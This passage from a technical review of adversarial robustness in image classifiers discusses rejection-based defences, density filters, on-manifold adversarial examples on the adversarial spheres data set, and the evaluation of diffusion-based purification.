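| TRADES, 16/255 | 21.1% | 21.9% |

The ten-step search therefore seems to be a decent substitute for the exhaustive one, at least against the attacks tested. CPR increases the radius by a factor of about 1.2 at 8/255 and 1.1 at 16/255, well below 2.

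The effect is larger on MNIST. The two base networks, trained at a radius of 0.3, correctly classify 84.7% and 89.3% of images at that radius and none at 0.4. With a consistency radius of 0.1, CPR should be about as accurate at 0.4 as the base network is at 0.3. Its measured accuracies at 0.4 are 90.4% and 86.7%. The second is 2.6 points below what a perfect check would guarantee, so here the search probably missed some label changes.

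### Where CPR loses

CPR also does worst on MNIST, at the training radius of 0.3. When rejecting an altered image adds no loss, CPR has the lowest loss, about 0.04. With a ramp rejection loss, the ranking changes.

| Price of refusing (MNIST, radius 0.3) | TRADES | TRADES with confidence threshold | TRADES with CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free for altered images | 0.107 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 0.107 | 0.065 | 0.058 |
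| Ramp, t = 3 | 0.107 | 0.068 | 0.078 |
| Ramp, t = 2 | 0.107 | 0.075 | 0.130 |
| Linear ramp, t = 1 | 0.107 | 0.095 | 0.292 |

With t = 2 or t = 1, the network does better without a reject option than with CPR. Chen and colleagues explain that digits with small changes are easy to label correctly, while CPR tends to refuse digits with large changes. These refusals come from the consistency radius. If an adversary moves a digit by 0.25, the check searches up to 0.35 from the original, where the network has had no training and its labels are unreliable. At the full radius, for 99.6% of the digits, attacks can find a version that CPR refuses or mislabels.

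The exact losses for the ramps are uncertain because Chen and colleagues measured the risk at ten values of α, with none between 0.5 and 1, and joined the points with straight lines. The risk on MNIST probably climbs steeply in that gap. If it jumps at α = 2/3, where the check first reaches beyond the training radius, the loss under the linear ramp would be about 0.36 instead of 0.29, and CPR would lose by more.

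### A separate verifier

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, try to gain some robustness without giving up the accuracy of an ordinary classifier. They keep that classifier fixed and adversarially train a copy of it, the verifier. The classifier chooses the label, and the system rejects the input if the verifier gives that label too low a probability. This takes only one pass through each network.

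During training, the attack pushes the classifier towards a wrong label and the verifier away from the correct one. It also pushes the classifier's internal activations towards those of a genuine image of the wrong class. According to Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own comparisons, matching activations mostly helps clean accuracy, and the adversarial training provides nearly all of the robustness.

The classifier labels 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the system rejects about 5.6% of clean images. At 8/255, about 57% of the attacks that fool the classifier also get past the verifier. This bypass rate varies by less than half a point across three attacks, two of which weren't used in training. The bypass rate isn't robust accuracy, but if attacks can fool the classifier on nearly every image, as they usually can with ordinary networks, the system's robust accuracy is at most about 40%.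 That is lower than a plain adversarially trained network's, though the system still labels at least 87% of clean images correctly.

An ℓ2 attack of radius 3 gets past the verifier about 96% of the time. The attack is strong for such small images because, spread evenly, it would change each pixel value by about 14/255, well beyond the training radius.

### The distance to the factor of two

By the halving theorem, CPR's 57% at 8/255 implies that a slow plain classifier, one with no reject option, can reach 57% at 4/255. The best plain classifier that Tramèr cites reaches about 79% at 4/255, so CPR easily passes his plausibility test. In the other direction, the theorem implies that a perfect consistency check on that classifier would reach about 79% at 8/255, about 22 points more than CPR.

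The two numbers come from different networks, which probably accounts for more than half of the gap. Linear interpolation between the TRADES network's clean accuracy and its accuracy at 8/255 suggests about 65% at 4/255. A perfect check with the full radius would therefore raise this network's accuracy at 8/255 to about 65%, and the remaining 14 points would have to come from a better network.

The other 8 points are available in principle, but with the full consistency radius they require, the TRADES network would answer correctly on only about 65% of clean images instead of 82%. On these estimates, each extra 1/255 of consistency radius raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about four points each.

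A more robust network can use a larger consistency radius. The RobustBench leader loses only about 2.3 points of accuracy for each 1/255 of perturbation between clean images and 8/255. If it may reject 5% of the clean images it labels correctly, it could use a radius of about 2/255, which would raise its accuracy under attack from 75% to about 80%. With the full radius, its accuracy would be about 84% both on clean images and under attack. These estimates are for a perfect search, and a ten-step search might do worse.

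## Rejecting unlikely inputs and adversarial examples on the data manifold

CPR rejects an input based on the labels the network gives to nearby points. Another kind of rule uses only the input and rejects it if such inputs are rare. Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. An attack like PGD follows the network's gradient and does nothing to keep the image natural, so it seems likely to end up where natural images are rare. A defender could therefore train a density model, which estimates how likely each input is under the distribution of the training data, and reject every input whose density is below a threshold. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace this proposal to a 1994 paper by Bishop. The nearest-neighbour rule with a threshold is a simple version.

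### Errors that look like data

Natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. A handwritten 7 in MNIST consists of 784 numbers, but its slant, size, stroke width and a few dozen other properties would describe most of how it differs from other 7s. Varying these properties produces images that form a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all images.

An adversarial example can lie on or off the data manifold. A 7 covered in faint speckle that no pen or scanner would produce is off the manifold. An on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified point that is plausible data, such as a slightly more slanted 7 that the network labels 1.

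A density threshold can reject the speckled 7, but it can't reject the slanted 7 without also rejecting clean images. If the slanted 7 is as likely as the median clean image, rejecting it means rejecting half of all clean images. Robust risk with rejection counts each of those rejections as an error. How well density rejection works therefore depends on how often a clean input has a plausible but misclassified point within the perturbation radius.

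### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Nobody knows the true probability density of photographs, so *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied artificial data whose density is known. Inputs lie on one of two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radius 1 for one class and 1.3 for the other. The density is constant on each sphere, so a density threshold either accepts every error on that sphere or rejects the whole sphere.

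They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, then tested it on 20 million new points and found no errors. To search for adversarial examples, they ran PGD but projected each step back onto the sphere the point came from, so every candidate was valid data with the original label. The search still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. That is very close, since the nearest two of 10,000 random points from this sphere were 1.25 apart.

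Their theorem says that something like this must happen to any classifier with a small but non-zero error rate. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier mislabels. Then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The proof uses an older geometric result that, among all error sets of a given size, the one with the greatest average distance from points on the sphere is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Nearly all points are therefore close to the equator, for any choice of pole. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, a distance of only 0.104.

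| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest average distance to an error, n = 500 | n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| 0.1% | 0.138 | 0.056 |
| One in a million | 0.213 | 0.086 |
| One in a billion | 0.268 | 0.108 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten million, from 1% to one in a billion, multiplies the distance by only 2.6. Most of the networks Gilmer and colleagues measured came close to the bound, whether they had two layers or eight.

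We can use the bound's geometry to calculate the risk with a perfect density filter, which rejects every point off the spheres. Assume the classifier is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere and the adversary has a radius of 0.15. In the best case for the classifier, the errors form a cap that begins 0.104 above the equator, and the adversary can reach it from any point down to about 0.046 below the equator. That is one standard deviation, so about 85% of points are within reach. A classifier that never errs on the spheres would have zero risk with this filter at any radius below 0.3, the gap between the spheres. Reducing the risk at radius 0.15 to 1% would require an error rate on clean points below one in 100 million.

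Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples on this data set have no distinguishing feature that a detector could use. Most errors are close to some correctly labelled point, so nearly every error is adversarial for some input.

### Are on-manifold errors just test errors?

Stutz and colleagues, who later designed CCAT, argued that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors. They assumed that the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold. If a misclassified image is plausible data, a large enough test set would contain similar images that the classifier also gets wrong. A classifier with no errors on the data distribution would therefore have no on-manifold adversarial examples.

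To find adversarial examples on the data manifold, Stutz et al. (2019) used a generative model that turns a short code into an image, and perturbed the code instead of the pixels. They tested real images and also synthetic ones, for which they knew the manifold. They found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, and that training on on-manifold ones improves accuracy on clean images. The first finding gives some support to filters that reject low-density inputs, because it means the usual attacks produce unlikely images. But an attacker who knows about the filter can search for adversarial examples among likely images.

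Equating on-manifold errors with test errors seems right by definition, but it is much less useful as a remedy, because the necessary accuracy can be unattainable and too high to measure. With a test set of 10,000 images, we can't distinguish an error rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

More training on clean data doesn't reliably get there either. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid,

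$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where z is a rotated copy of the input. It separates the spheres perfectly exactly when every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. With unlimited data, training found such a solution. With a million examples, most of the 500 values fell outside the range, although the estimated error rate was one in 100 billion or lower. On a typical input the wrong values cancel out, and an adversary looks for an input where they don't. In another run, they started from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

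On the spheres, a method that uses the separation between classes does better. In 500 dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from any point on the inner one. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a classifier by connecting points that are closer than a threshold just above 1.41. This connects all the points on the inner sphere and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated. Moving the test point slightly doesn't change this, so the classifier is robust without rejecting any inputs.

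*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) shows how to turn a very accurate classifier into one with a robustness guarantee. On the spheres, however, the guaranteed radius is smaller than the best possible radius by a factor that grows as the acceptable risk under attack shrinks.

The link between accuracy and robustness is weaker for real images than for the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues imagined an error set for MNIST that contains 1% of the digits and lies at the far end of the direction in which digits vary most. The average distance to this set is 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so it could in principle become much more robust without becoming more accurate. The adversarially trained MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues was more robust but less accurate, with an estimated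 distance of 5.0 and an error rate of 1.4%, though the true distance is probably somewhat smaller.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, says that the spheres bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because real data may be closer to a structured manifold than to a uniform sphere. That seems fair, but high accuracy still isn't enough for robustness, since a network can be accurate on clean data and have errors nearby that no test set would reveal. A linear model in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) shows the same thing for attacks that preserve the true label. The error equals the clean error for very small attacks and rises to 100% as the attacks grow.

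### Density models misjudge unusual inputs

So far the filter has used the true density. Real filters have to use a learned estimate, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that the usual models give very inaccurate ones. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density for every image, on CIFAR-10. They measured the density it assigned to other images in bits per dimension, which is roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value under the model, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

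| Images given to a model trained on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| Images of a single constant colour | 0.589 |

The model's log-density is 1.075 bits higher per pixel value for images of house numbers than for CIFAR-10 test images. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical house number gets a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image, even though the model was trained on CIFAR-10. A rule that rejects the least likely 5% of CIFAR-10 images would accept almost all the house numbers, and the blank squares too.

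Two other types of density model trained on CIFAR-10 also gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, as did a group of five Glow models with averaged likelihoods. The error isn't symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images a lower density.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that it has about the same average pixel values but less variation around them. Suppose a model has learned that each number in an image follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Inputs with the same mean but variance v have an average log density that is higher by (1 − v)/2 for each number. With v = 0.25 and 3,072 numbers, the difference adds up to 1,152, so their density is typically e¹¹⁵² times higher. The most likely input of all is the one where every number is 0, although the model would essentially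 never generate it. They confirmed that pulling an image's pixels towards mid-grey raises its likelihood.

They studied ordinary images from other data sets, not attacks, but the greying effect suggests how an attacker could get past a density filter. With a radius of 8/255, the attacker could use part of the perturbation to reduce the image's contrast, which would raise its density, and the rest to change the classifier's prediction.

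### What later detectors changed

One fix, called a typicality test, is to reject inputs whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies such a test to a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images, and reports significant gains in distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers and constant images.

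Another approach is to estimate the density of a network's feature vectors instead of pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found that a diffusion model's likelihood in this feature space detects unusual inputs about as well as the leading methods. They attribute the earlier failures to properties of pixel space, not to likelihood itself.

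Neither repair was designed to resist an adversary, and both seem likely to be vulnerable to one. A typicality test compares a single number with its usual value, and an attacker who can adjust 3,072 pixel values can probably keep that number near its usual value while changing the predicted label. An attacker may also be able to move an image to a region of feature space where clean images of another class are common. Carlini and Wagner evaded a detector of this kind in 2017.

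Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that likelihood is the optimal detector if the unusual inputs are uniformly distributed. The best test compares an input's density under the clean data with its density under the alternative, and when the alternative is uniform, only the density under the clean data varies. But an adversary doesn't choose inputs uniformly. The best attack against a density filter is an input that has high density under the clean data and that the classifier gets wrong.

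Diffusion models can also be used to detect unlikely inputs without computing their density. The noise that the model predicts in an image gives the score, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that scores are typically larger in low-density regions, and cites a 2021 result by Yoon and colleagues that the size of the score can separate adversarial images from clean ones. But *Geometry over Density* (2026) points out that the learned score is unreliable on inputs unlike the training data, which are the inputs the detector is meant to recognise.

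### Purifying instead of refusing

The same models can repair an input. In diffusion-based purification, the defender adds noise to the image, uses a diffusion model to remove it step by step, and classifies the result. The noise is meant to mask the adversarial change, and the denoising is meant to bring the image back onto the data manifold.

Purification closely resembles Tramèr's way of turning a classifier with a reject option into one without, but it replaces his infeasible search for an accepted point with a fast guess at the nearest plausible image. If a density filter were robust at 8/255 and the guess always landed on an accepted point close enough to the original, purification would be robust at 4/255, but nothing guarantees that the guess will land on such a point.

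Purification is hard to evaluate because the attacker has to compute gradients through the whole denoising process, which can take several hundred steps. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that most work on these defences treated an attack that avoids the defence's own gradients as the strongest adaptive attack, and questions whether it is. *NADD* (2026) proposes a new purification method and uses only 38 denoising steps on CIFAR-10 to make full gradients feasible, averaging them over 20 random runs. Where full gradients would take too much computation, it attacks a shortened version of the process.

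Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, make exact gradients practical for long processes by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. Attacks that use exact gradients find weaknesses that attacks using approximate gradients missed. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences and that PGD with gradients averaged over random runs is a better test, but it still uses AutoAttack with full gradients for a fair comparison with adversarial training. Robust accuracies for purification are therefore best read as upper limits, especially older ones based on approximate gradients.

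### When refusing unlikely inputs can work

A density filter removes off-manifold errors but not on-manifold ones. It should work when the classes are separated by more than the perturbation radius and the classifier makes almost no mistakes on plausible inputs. Yang and colleagues found that the first condition holds for real image data sets at the usual radii. The second condition is harder to meet, and the density model must also be accurate at the points an attacker would choose.

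*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) makes the most optimistic recent case. It uses small input changes to attack a world model, a network that predicts future video frames so that a robot can plan its actions. Its detector measures how much the model's denoiser would still change the predicted frames, on the theory that corrupted predictions leave the manifold the model has learned. At the smallest of three perturbation sizes, the detector had an AUC of 0.89 and caught 62% of attacks while flagging 5% of clean inputs. At the two larger sizes, it caught every attack.

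An adaptive attacker who gave enough weight to evasion pushed the AUC below 0.5. The paper argues that the defence still holds, because an attacker who stays on the manifold can no longer corrupt the predictions. This may be true of that model, but the evidence is the designers' own test of one adaptive attack. The argument also assumes that the manifold contains no harmful points, which is false on the spheres.

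Attackers can already search the manifold of photographs. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images, describes an attack that optimises the internal code of a pre-trained diffusion model, much as Stutz and colleagues searched the codes of an earlier generative model. A filter based on a similar diffusion model would be unlikely to reject the results. But these attacks aren't limited to a fixed pixel radius, so they don't show how many photographs have a plausible, misclassified neighbour within 8/255.
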